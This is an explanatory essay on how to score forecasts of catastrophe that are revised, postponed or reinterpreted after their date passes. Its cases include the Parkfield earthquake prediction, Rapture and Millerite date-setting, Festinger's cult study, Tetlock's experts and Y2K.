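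Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four measures, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so this one result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1, far more than a quiet century would favour the superforecasters. But it is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone could expect very fast progress and still think the danger small. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts on that subject were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

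Accuracy on short-run questions has so far not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust, although the Forecasting Research Institute had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. In a separate project, the institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, whose estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by roughly 20 percentage points. It looked for questions with earlier answers that might bring the two sides closer, but those resolving by 2030 were expected to close the gap by only about one point.

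## When the forecaster changes the date

Suppose someone wrote in January 2016 that a blight would destroy most of the world's wheat harvest by the end of 2025, and later changed the date to 2035. If they changed it in January 2019 because plant breeders had found a resistant wheat, the change was a revision of a forecast that could still have come true, which is often good practice. If they changed it in January 2026, the 2025 forecast had already failed, and the change was a postponement, which makes a new forecast but doesn't undo that failure.

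In both cases, the scorer logs every version with its publication date and scores each one for the time it stood. When 2025 ends without a blight, the scorer marks the 2025 version as failed and notes that its author withdrew it in January 2019. The withdrawn version still counts because farmers may have acted on it for three years. Also, if a revision erased the earlier version, anyone could publish a frightening date and quietly move it the week before it fell due. The failed mark may seem harsh on an author who was honest enough to correct the date, but the author still gets credit for changing it early because the score takes account of how long each version stood.

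### A 24-month example

Suppose four forecasters each start by predicting a 60% chance that a blight will strike within 24 months, and no blight strikes. For each forecaster, the scorer calculates the Brier score of the forecast in effect on each day, then averages the daily scores.

| What the forecaster did | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stayed at 60% throughout | 0.36 |
| Dropped to 20% after 18 months | 0.28 |
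| Dropped to 20% on the last day | 0.36 (better by less than 0.001) |
| Lowered the figure a little every day as time ran out | 0.15 |

The 0.28 is (18 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.04) / 24. If the scorer had looked only at final forecasts, the person who changed on the last day and the person who changed six months earlier would both have scored 0.04.

The forecaster who never moved from 60% was in effect raising their estimate of the monthly risk. A 60% chance over 24 months implies a hazard rate of about 3.7% a month, but a 60% chance over the last six months implies about 14%. If the rate stays at 3.7%, the chance of a blight in the last six months is 20%. The person who dropped to 20% was describing the same danger with less time left, so a critic would be wrong to call that backing down. The forecaster in the last row made the same adjustment daily.

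Forecasting platforms average scores in much the same way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a prediction stands until its author updates it, and that each one counts in proportion to how long it stood. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. On its Baseline scale, higher is better and a constant 50% scores 0. Staying at 60% through the 24 quiet months would score −32, and dropping to 20% after 18 months would score about −7.

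A question about a catastrophe can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. If the platform averaged scores over only the days before the event, a forecaster could raise their score by saying 99% at the start, when only a Yes could end the question, and lowering the figure later. Metaculus prevents this by giving every day between the event and the scheduled close a score of 0 and including those days in the average, which fixes the weight of each day in advance. A 99% forecast on a 24-month question that resolved Yes after one month would earn about +4 instead of +99.

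Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which use only the forecast in place at one specified time. They suit a scorer with an incomplete log, provided the scorer chooses the time before looking at how the forecast changed.

### Changes that anyone could have predicted

A time-weighted score measures how good the forecasts were, but not whether the forecaster revised them honestly. That requires a separate test. If a forecaster gives the blight 60% today but expects to say 40% next month, whatever happens in between, they already have their reasons for saying 40% and should say it now. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next month, weighted by how likely they are to hold each.

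A steady decline can pass this test. With 24 months to go and a hazard rate of 3.7% a month, the probability that the blight strikes in that time is about 60%. There is a 3.7% chance that it strikes this month, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 96.3% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the probability to about 58.4%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still about 60%, even though a small fall is much more likely than a jump.

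Suppose a forecaster said in 1986 that the blight would strike in 2006, give or take five years. In 1996 they said 2016, in 2006 they said 2026, and in 2016 they said 2036, always with the same margin. By the third forecast, anyone could have predicted the fourth. If the forecaster could have foreseen in 1986 that they would be saying 2016 ten years later, they should have said 2016 to begin with. But the same argument then applies to 2016, and after that to 2026, so it rules out every date. The forecaster actually believed, or should have believed, something much vaguer than "2006, give or take five years".

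An honest forecast can sound similar. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate can say every year that there is a 50% chance of a blight within the next 20 years. The date by which a blight is as likely as not moves later each year, but the forecaster allowed for that from the start by giving 20 quiet years an even chance. Longer quiet periods still count against the forecast, since it gave 40 quiet years a probability of only 25% and 60 only 12.5%. The forecaster should also be learning about the rate as the years pass, so if the figure never changes, they must have been extremely sure of it at the beginning. The scorer can tell the two forecasters apart by the width of their ranges, since a wide range that keeps moving may pass the test but a narrow one fails.

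A few revisions in the same direction prove little. If good and bad news were equally likely, an honest forecaster who revised three times would have a 1 in 8 chance of moving the date later every time. Among 40 such forecasters, about five would do so by luck, and critics will quote those five. For catastrophes, 1 in 8 is too low, because each quiet year tends to move the expected date slightly later, and rare large moves in the other direction, such as when the disaster happens, balance these small ones. A scorer should therefore look at the size of the revisions as well as their direction. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress whose writers have since changed their dates.

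The test becomes powerful with a long record. Ten moves of similar size, each in response to news, would all go in the same direction by chance only about 1 time in 1,000. Another check is to ask outsiders to guess the direction of each revision before it appears. If they do much better than chance, after allowing for the quiet years, the forecaster is ignoring something outsiders can see.

### Parkfield, 1985 to 2004

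Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. So few people live nearby that another would not be a catastrophe, but the case is useful because government scientists published a date and a probability for the next earthquake, missed, and had to explain publicly what the miss meant.

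Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, assumed that strain builds up on the fault at a constant rate until it reaches a fixed breaking point. The 1934 earthquake came about a decade too soon to fit this model. They suggested that a smaller shock had set it off early, and they left the 1934 earthquake out when they fitted a line through the dates of the others. The line put the next earthquake at the start of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years on either side, so they expected it before 1993. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake, but under it, they wrote, "there can be no late characteristic Parkfield earthquakes".

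There are several versions of this forecast. The official announcement that April, USGS's *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), gave a probability of over 90% for an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 between 1985 and 1993. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, starts the period in 1987. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) objects that the usual 95% interval assigned some probability to the years before 1985, which had already passed without the earthquake, and that a proper 95% limit would have ended in October 1991. The scorer doesn't need to choose between these versions, because no such earthquake occurred by any of the deadlines.

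USGS and the state of California had meanwhile filled the area with instruments, which they also used to make short-term forecasts. In October 1992 a smaller earthquake triggered the highest alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The expected earthquake did not happen in that time. A scorer would record the alert as a separate forecast with a Brier score of 0.14 and leave the long-term forecast unchanged.

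### The official evaluation

In mid-1992, a few months before the deadline, the national council that had endorsed the forecast appointed a working group to evaluate it. The timing was wise because nobody could then say that the council had chosen its questions to suit the result. The group's final report, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), refers to the "failure of this specific prediction" and describes the model behind it as too simple for Parkfield. Measurements had shown that the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966 were less alike than the model required. The group added that the original calculation should have included the chance that the model was wrong, which would have widened the window.

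Forecasts with narrow dates often leave out the chance that the model behind them is wrong. The 95% was the probability of an earthquake by 1993 if the model was right. Suppose Bakun and Lindh had given the model a 70% chance of being right and had otherwise relied on the average of one earthquake every 22 years, which gives a 37% chance over ten years. The combined probability would have been 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 78%, and the Brier score if no earthquake occurred would have been 0.60 instead of 0.90.

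The working group also reported a new estimate of the probability of an earthquake, about 10% a year. At that rate, the expected earthquake stays about ten years away however long people wait. The estimate still passes the test for honest revision, because it makes a long wait quite possible. The preliminary version, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), described a relatively high probability of an earthquake within "a few years". The final version changed this to "a decade or so", which fits 10% a year much better.

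The group rejected the idea that the whole experiment had "failed" because the window had closed. That is fair, since the instruments were mainly meant to record an earthquake whenever one came. But a scorer is concerned only with whether the forecast succeeded, which is a separate question.

### The earthquake arrives

On September 28, 2004, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Parkfield. USGS (2004) headlined its news release "A Strong Earthquake Shakes Central California Fulfilling USGS' Parkfield Forecast". NASA Earth Observatory wrote that the earthquake came over a decade late but that its magnitude and behaviour fulfilled the prediction.

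CISN, the state's earthquake monitoring network, was more careful. In *Comparison with the forecast*, it credited the forecast with the right stretch of fault and a similar magnitude, but judged that the timing had "clearly failed". The earthquake's behaviour did not match well either. It ruptured the fault from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966. Foreshocks of about magnitude 5 had come 17 minutes before the main shocks of 1934 and 1966, but none came in 2004.

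In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) called the prediction unsuccessful. They argued that the 2004 earthquake would not have satisfied it even if it had come on time, because its character was different and chance alone could explain it. They also called the prediction too vague to meet the accepted definition of one, whereas USGS describes it as unusually precise about place, time and magnitude. Both descriptions have some merit, since the forecast was far more precise than most but nobody had written down exactly which earthquakes would qualify. That gap did not matter before 1993, because no earthquake came close to qualifying.

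The forecast failed when its window closed, and the earthquake in 2004 could not change that. The case against the model is also strong. Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* compares it with a rival hypothesis that gives a random earthquake a 37% chance in ten years. An earthquake on time would have favoured the model by only about 2.6 to 1 (95% against 37%), but ten years without one favoured the random hypothesis by about 13 to 1 (63% against 5%). Jackson wrote that only weak conclusions follow when a 95% forecast fails, and observed that most of the scientists involved adjusted the numbers and kept the theory. That is reasonable for the broad idea that some faults break fairly regularly, but it seems too lenient for this particular model, which ruled out a late earthquake altogether.

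The Parkfield earthquake came almost 17 years after the central date, more than three times the stated margin, and that delay is too long to blame on bad luck. Bakun and Lindh had warned in 1985 that they did not know how the large 1983 earthquake at nearby Coalinga would affect the timing, so a scorer should take that excuse seriously. But Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report estimates that the Coalinga earthquake delayed the Parkfield one by a few years at most. They conclude that simple models of recurrence did not work for the 2004 earthquake.

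The timing was most of what the Parkfield forecast added, so the defence that "only the timing" was wrong is weak, though it is appealing, partly for psychological reasons. Anyone who knew the history already expected another earthquake of about magnitude 6 there eventually. If such earthquakes occurred at random, once every 22 years on average, the probability of one between April 1985 and September 2004 was about 59%. CISN notes that the earthquake was not late by the standards of newer models, which allow for much less regular intervals. This counts in favour of the newer models, but it doesn't excuse a forecast that relied on an older one.

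The revised forecast did better. With a 10% chance of an earthquake each year from the start of 1993, there was a 29% chance of waiting at least until September 2004, so the wait was unremarkable. Keeping the instruments in place was also worthwhile, because the 2004 earthquake was the best recorded in the world up to that time.

### A rule for late arrivals

When a predicted event happens after its deadline, the forecast still counts as failed. The scorer should record the delay next to the forecaster's margin of error, because a year's delay is minor if the margin was ten years but serious if it was a month. Any credit for correctly predicting the place or type of event depends on how likely such an event was by then without assuming the forecaster's theory. If the theory ruled out a delay, the late event is evidence against it. If the forecaster published a new forecast before the event,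 the scorer should score it separately.

This rule can seem absurd when the miss is small. If the blight strikes on January 3, 2026, a forecast that it would strike by the end of 2025 has failed by three days, and most people would feel the forecaster was basically right. Jackson describes the same difficulty with earthquakes just outside a predicted area, where people are tempted to "bend the boundaries". The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving probabilities for several dates in advance. If the forecaster had said 50% by the end of 2025, 70% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040, the blight would have missed the first date but met the other two. The Brier scores would be 0.25, 0.09 and 0.02, which are respectable without any leniency from the scorer.

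### A date that moved by thirteen days

Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, set an unusually clear deadline for the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up to heaven. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) reports that, by Mhlakela's account, Jesus had named September 23 and 24, 2025, in a dream and said, "I will come to take my church."

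Both days passed normally. According to ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates Is ‘One of the Biggest Scumbags’* (2025), Mhlakela then told followers to add 13 days, because a friend had pointed out the difference between the modern calendar and the older Julian one. That gives October 6 and 7, but Mhlakela named October 7 and 8 and said he was "a billion percent sure". The scorer should enter this as 100%, the maximum that scoring rules allow. He declined to apologise because, he said, his message was not wrong. IBTimes UK's *Pastor Tells His Audience 'You Are About to See the Lord'* (2026) reported another date, October 12 to 13, 2026, which has also passed.

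The calendar correction came after the deadline, so this was a postponement and the September forecast failed. The scorer does not have to judge the reason for the correction, because even an excellent reason for choosing a new date would support only the new forecast. In this case the reason was poor. Mike Winger, a Christian apologist, pointed out that Jews use the Hebrew calendar for their festivals, not the Julian one, and that Mhlakela had earlier described the Rapture as "14 days away", which means the same day in any calendar.

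The Parkfield scientists also offered a new estimate after their window closed. Unlike Mhlakela, who changed the date but remained just as certain, the working group called the old forecast a failure, explained what was wrong with the model and expressed much less confidence in the new estimate.

### Counting a serial postponer

Mhlakela has made at least three failed forecasts, and each should count separately in his record. Counting them as one would reward him for postponing and be unfair to a preacher who named a single date, missed it and stopped.

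However, they are not three independent tests of the idea behind them. Suppose one forecaster announces every January from 2016 to 2025 that the wheat blight will strike that year, and another says once, in January 2016, that it will strike by the end of 2025. After ten normal harvests, the annual forecaster has ten failures and the other has one. But both were forecasting the same ten harvests, so their failures give the same evidence about whether blight is a real danger. If a real blight would take a century on average to arrive, ten years without one is only weak evidence against the danger, however many times someone forecast it.

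The ten failures are better evidence about how the forecaster chooses dates, but even there they aren't independent, because one mistake about how fast the fungus spreads can make all ten dates wrong. After the first few misses, another gives the scorer little new information.

A scorer can handle this by giving all versions of one prediction a shared label. Every version counts in the forecaster's personal record. For evidence about the danger itself, the scorer adds up the time without the catastrophe that the versions cover together, counting each year once. Three postponements that cover thirty years are therefore much stronger evidence against a danger than three that cover thirteen months. Metaculus does something comparable in its tournaments, where it usually changes the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others.

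## When the forecaster reinterprets a prediction after the date has passed

A forecaster who misses a date can, instead of naming a new one, change their account of what should have happened on the old date or argue that the miss shouldn't count. Suppose somebody wrote in January 2016 that a blight would destroy most of the world's wheat harvest by the end of 2025. In January 2026, after ten ordinary harvests, they announce that the blight did arrive but lives in the roots and has not yet harmed the grain.

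The scorer treats the 2016 forecast and the later claim about roots as separate claims. The forecast was about the harvest, and it failed. The claim about roots fits all ten harvests, but it gets no credit for that because its author already knew how they had turned out. It can earn credit only by correctly predicting something nobody knows yet, such as what plant scientists will find when they dig up roots the following summer.

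New facts about what happened can justify changing a verdict without changing what the forecast means. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. If someone had forecast in 1978 that germs from a Soviet weapons laboratory would kill dozens of people by 1980, a scorer would have marked the forecast as failed in 1981 and should have changed that to "came true" in 1992.

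### Six replies to a missed date

Most explanations for a missed date take one of six forms. Any of the six can be right, so the scorer needs to know what evidence would support each.

| Reply | Evidence that would support it | Score for the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It happened, but invisibly" | Traces of an event that meets the original threshold, which a sceptic could also find | Came true if the traces exist, otherwise failed |
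| "It almost happened" | Records from the time that show how close it came | Failed, with the near miss noted as separate evidence |
| "It is only late" | A cause of delay that others can check, and a new date published before the event | Failed, and the new date is a new forecast |
| "The conditions changed" | A condition in the original text | Void if the text has the condition, otherwise failed |
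| "The warning prevented it" | Worse results in places that ignored the warning | Void if the text said "unless" and people acted, otherwise failed |
| "It was never a prediction" | Wording from the time that presents the event as a mere possibility | No failure if the wording bears this out, otherwise failed |

A forecaster's claim that a predicted event is only late is most convincing when the explanation comes before the event. The astronomer Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758. In November 1758, before anyone had seen it, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had slowed it down. He calculated that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on March 13, at the edge of his margin. Other mathematicians could check his reason for the delay because it relied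 on the law of gravity they already used, and his new date could also have proved wrong.

When a forecaster says that a failed forecast was never a prediction, the scorer has to check the original text. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985), an article on how religious groups respond to failed prophecies, retells the case of a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. On July 4 about 135 people entered fallout shelters, where they stayed for 42 days. After they came out, they reread their leader's recorded prophecies and concluded that none had predicted an imminent attack. They may have been right about the wording. But people who spend six weeks in fallout shelters usually have some reason to expect an attack, so a scorer should also find out what the leader told them while they were building the shelters. If she said that war was about to begin, the scorer should score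 that statement.

### The Millerites and October 22, 1844

The followers of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State, are a famous example of people claiming that a predicted event happened invisibly. Miller started from a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." He took each day to stand for a year and started counting in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about rebuilding Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives AD 1843, but there was no year 0, so 2,300 full years actually end in 1844. Miller thought the sanctuary was the earth, which fire would cleanse when Jesus returned.

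| Predicted time | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 21, 1843 to March 21, 1844 | Miller's count, fitted to a Jewish year | Failed |
| April 18, 1844 | The same year in the calendar of the Karaite Jews | Failed |
| October 22, 1844 | The Day of Atonement in the Karaite calendar | Failed |

Melton gives October 1843 as Miller's first date. Adventist Faith's *Hiram Edson* says that Miller never set a specific date and only estimated a period from the spring of 1843 to the spring of 1844. This difference doesn't matter to a scorer, because the end of the estimated period also serves as a deadline.

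After the April date passed, Miller wrote, "I confess my error, and acknowledge my disappointment", but added that he still believed the day was near. Other Millerites were already trying out explanations. *Foundations of the Seventh-day Adventist Message and Mission* describes how they found a delay foretold in the Book of Habakkuk, where a verse about a vision reads, "though it tarry, wait for it". Josiah Litch, one of the movement's leaders, suggested that they had the right time but the wrong event. At a camp meeting in New Hampshire in August, the preacher Samuel Snow proposed a new date, October 22. According to Christianity Today, its supporters spoke of a "tarrying time" of seven months and ten days, and Miller eventually accepted the date.

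On October 22, a group of believers waited until midnight in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York. Some went home at dawn. Another Millerite, Henry Emmons, wrote that he lay prostrate for two days, "sick with disappointment". The episode became known as the Great Disappointment. Christianity Today reports that most of Miller's followers were completely disillusioned, while Melton writes that most of an estimated 50,000 followers still believed Jesus would come soon. Both could be true, since a person can lose faith in Miller and his dates and still expect Jesus to return. Some set new dates in 1845 and 1854, but fewer people accepted each one.

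Edson found a different answer the next morning. He concluded that the sanctuary in Daniel was in heaven, and that on October 22 Jesus had entered its inner room for the first time rather than leaving the sanctuary to come to earth. Jesus had begun work there, he believed, that he must finish before he returns. Those who agreed with Edson became the Seventh-day Adventists. Their church still teaches that in 1844 Christ entered the "second and last phase" of his ministry in heaven, which includes judging who among the dead and the living is worthy of his kingdom.

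| | The claim before October 22 | The later teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event takes place | On earth | In heaven |
| What people see on the day | Jesus in the clouds | An ordinary Tuesday |
| What happens to the earth | Fire purifies it | Nothing |
| What would count against the claim | An ordinary Wednesday | No observation on earth |

The later teaching keeps the date and the arithmetic but no longer has any observable consequences. Someone who accepts it expects to observe the same things on October 22 as someone who thinks nothing happened in heaven. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore 1, and no record or observation of that day could favor either one. Melton calls this kind of change spiritualization, and thinks it is the most common way for religious groups to deal with a failed prophecy over the long term.

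The Adventist teaching about heaven could still be true. Adventists base it on scripture and don't claim to have seen anything in the sky. A scorer can only say that the forecast for October 22 failed, that the teaching can't be scored, and that the Church's continuing expectation of a visible return is pending because it has no date.

Bahá'ís also think Miller had roughly the right year. They believe the prophecy came true in Persia in May 1844, when the Báb, the forerunner of their religion, declared himself the Promised One. Unlike Edson's event, this one took place on earth, and the Báb began teaching openly that October. But nobody could have identified it in advance from Miller's sermons, and if people may choose the event after the date has passed, they can find a suitable one in most years.

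A reinterpretation can also include a new prediction. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, then 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. Melton recounts that several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no child came, and she died soon afterwards. One of her followers, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which nobody could check. Then he predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When that failed too, Turner lost his credibility to a rival who said the wait would be indefinite. Turner had one clear failure and his rival had none, but only because Turner made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

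### Do believers always double down?

The Millerites were among the historical examples in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book is mainly about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would pick up her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin wrote down a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

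According to the psychologists, the believers avoided publicity before the date but telephoned newspapers and welcomed converts after it passed. The psychologists attributed the change to the pain of a clash between belief and fact, which winning new believers eases. Festinger called the clash cognitive dissonance, and the case became the standard evidence that people respond to a failed prophecy by committing more strongly to their beliefs.

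In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the main claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it.

- **Recruiting began before the date.** Martin's chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* did, in September 1954. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".
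- **The researchers interfered.** Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night itself he mocked her first explanation and left the house. He then returned and declared that his doubts had gone, and only then did she write the message about the light. Another observer faked messages from space.
- **The belief did not last.** An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment. The group soon broke up. Martin went on teaching for decades under another name, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that followers later compiled never defend the flood prediction.

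Kelly also found that Festinger's accounts are inconsistent. The 1956 book describes only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that Martin's 25 to 30 followers "believed completely" in the messages.

Kelly's evidence on recruiting and interference is strong, but he goes a little far in saying that Martin recanted. She told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Neither was admitting an error. Their statements are closer to what Melton calls spiritualization, although they didn't try to spread the idea. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* makes a similar point and quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly answers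 that only belief in the failed prophecy, or in the message that replaced it, would support the book's claim. That is the right standard for a scorer, because believing in UFOs doesn't involve any prediction about December 21.

Later studies also count against the idea that believers always grow more committed after a prediction fails. The Pentecostal group in the shelters made no extra effort to win converts. Kelly cites research on a Baha'i sect that shrank and lost enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less after theirs. Melton had already argued in 1985 that the psychologists' claim about recruiting should be dropped, although he also thought that times of testing tend to strengthen groups. Kelly disputes this, finding that of five groups Melton used as examples of survival, two broke up at once, one lost many members and the fate of one is unknown.

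*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, a review by Kelly (2025), argues that collapse is the most common outcome for a group after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. If so, the Seventh-day Adventists are a poor guide to what usually happens. Believers sometimes reinterpret a failure and carry on, but not always, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many do.

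A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argued that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a better example of doubling down than Martin's group, because they saw their theory fail and then went out to win converts for it.

The flood forecast failed on December 21, 1954, whether or not its believers went on to recruit others.

### Experts who were almost right

Professional forecasters also explain away their failures. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Philip Tetlock collected specialists' forecasts about world politics and questioned them again once the outcomes were known. Most of those who had been wrong had not seriously changed their beliefs, and many said they had been almost right. In a follow-up paper the next year, he reported that mistaken specialists who strongly defended their forecasts tended to stay as confident as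 before, while those who didn't became less confident.

For example, some specialists expected in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Afterwards they tended to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and that they would have been right if it had.

Tetlock warned against dismissing such replies as excuses, because each of them could be correct. The coup did happen, and better planning might have saved it. But a scorer has to count both the attempt and its collapse. Suppose the chance of a serious coup attempt was 60% under the hardliner theory and 20% under a rival theory. The attempt then favours the hardliner theory by 3 to 1. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt collapsing was 30% under the hardliner theory, which assumed the hardliners were strong, and 80% under the rival. The collapse then favours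 the rival by about 2.7 to 1. Together the two events favour the hardliner theory by only about 1.1 to 1, so the near miss is hardly evidence for either theory.

A second check is whether the forecaster would be as lenient with other people. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reviews Tetlock's 2005 book on a much larger forecasting project that ran for almost twenty years. Experts in that project often called their own misses near misses, but almost none wanted to excuse other people's misses in the same way.

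Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* divides experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs objected that the scoring was unfair, so Tetlock adjusted it to test their objection. One adjustment reduced the penalty for errors that an expert considered "the right mistake", such as overestimating a danger out of caution. Another gave partial credit to experts who said the predicted event had almost happened or might still happen.

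Under the Brier score, an event that didn't happen normally counts as 0. A scorer who accepts that it came close might give partial credit and count it as 0.3 or 0.5.

| Value given to the near miss | Score for a 90% forecast | Score for a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Even if the scorer generously counts the prediction as 0.3 true, the person who said 90% still scores far worse. They catch up only if the scorer treats an event that didn't happen as half true. Tetlock's adjustments were more elaborate, but Collins reports that none of them brought the hedgehogs' scores level with the foxes'.

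Some hedgehogs said instead that the study was too short and that long-run trends would prove them right. Collins points out that this doesn't work as a defence of hedgehogs in general, because their ideologies were so different that only a few of them could be right about the long run.

How far forecasters revise their probabilities after a miss may be more revealing than their explanations. Tetlock calculated how far a surprising result should have moved each expert's beliefs, given the odds stated beforehand. Foxes moved about 59% of the way and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert should have dropped from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. A scorer can make the same comparison for anyone who stated probabilities before and after a miss.

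### "The warning prevented it"

In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers warned that on January 1, 2000 these programs would take "00" to mean 1900. Some people predicted that power grids, banks and transport would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the problem, which became known as the Y2K bug. There were scattered faults that day but no catastrophe. Critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while many programmers said that the repairs had worked.

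Both sides would expect a quiet day in a well-prepared country, so one can't settle the dispute. Countries that prepared less are more informative. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they also had few serious failures. This is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, which implied that a country with many unrepaired systems would be in serious trouble.

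It is weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste. Countries that spent little often depended less on computers. They also benefited from other people's work, since a software company that fixed a program for its American customers could send the same version to Italy. Those that started late could concentrate on the faults others had already found to be serious.

A comparison of similar offices would avoid most of these problems. Suppose 200 offices repair their payroll program and 200 others, with the same program and supplier, do not. Someone who thinks the repairs mattered predicts failures in about 60 of the unrepaired offices and 2 of the repaired ones. If the results are close to that, the repairs prevented real trouble, but if only three of the unrepaired offices have failures, the repairs achieved little.

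Programmers could test for a fault before the date by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program, and they could check a repair the same way. These tests could not establish whether thousands of simultaneous faults would have caused a disaster, because that depends on how quickly people notice problems such as a wrong bill or a stopped machine and work around them.

The scorer marks an unconditional forecast that the power grids would collapse on January 1, 2000 as failed. If the forecast was that they would collapse "unless engineers repair them", the scorer marks it void where engineers made the repairs, and failed where they left most systems unrepaired and the power stayed on. That the repairs prevented a disaster is a separate causal claim, and supporting it requires comparing places that made the repairs with places that left most systems unrepaired.

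Many forecasts of catastrophe don't allow such a comparison. If a forecaster says their warnings prevented a nuclear war, the scorer can't observe what would have happened without those warnings. The forecaster could be right, but the scorer has no grounds for giving them credit.

### How scientists rescue a theory

Amending a forecast after it fails can be legitimate, and scientists have saved some excellent theories that way. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, but few astronomers gave up on the theory. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. In September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

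Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, which also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit. He proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1970) distinguished good amendments from bad ones. He argued that scientists protect the central ideas of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around them. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures after they happen. The Neptune hypothesis was a progressive amendment. The Vulcan hypothesis also predicted something new, so astronomers could find out that it was wrong.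 Edson's amendment to Miller's prophecy predicted nothing that anyone on earth could observe.

In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways of making a belief more or less invulnerable to evidence. An immunising strategy is an argument that a defender brings in from outside the belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the system itself. By these definitions, a forecaster who decides after a missed date that God's days are longer than ours is using an immunising strategy. If the prophecy had included that doctrine from the start, the doctrine would be a defence mechanism. A scorer can spot a defence mechanism when first recording the claim and mark the claim as unscorable, but an immunising strategy appears only after the claim has a verdict.

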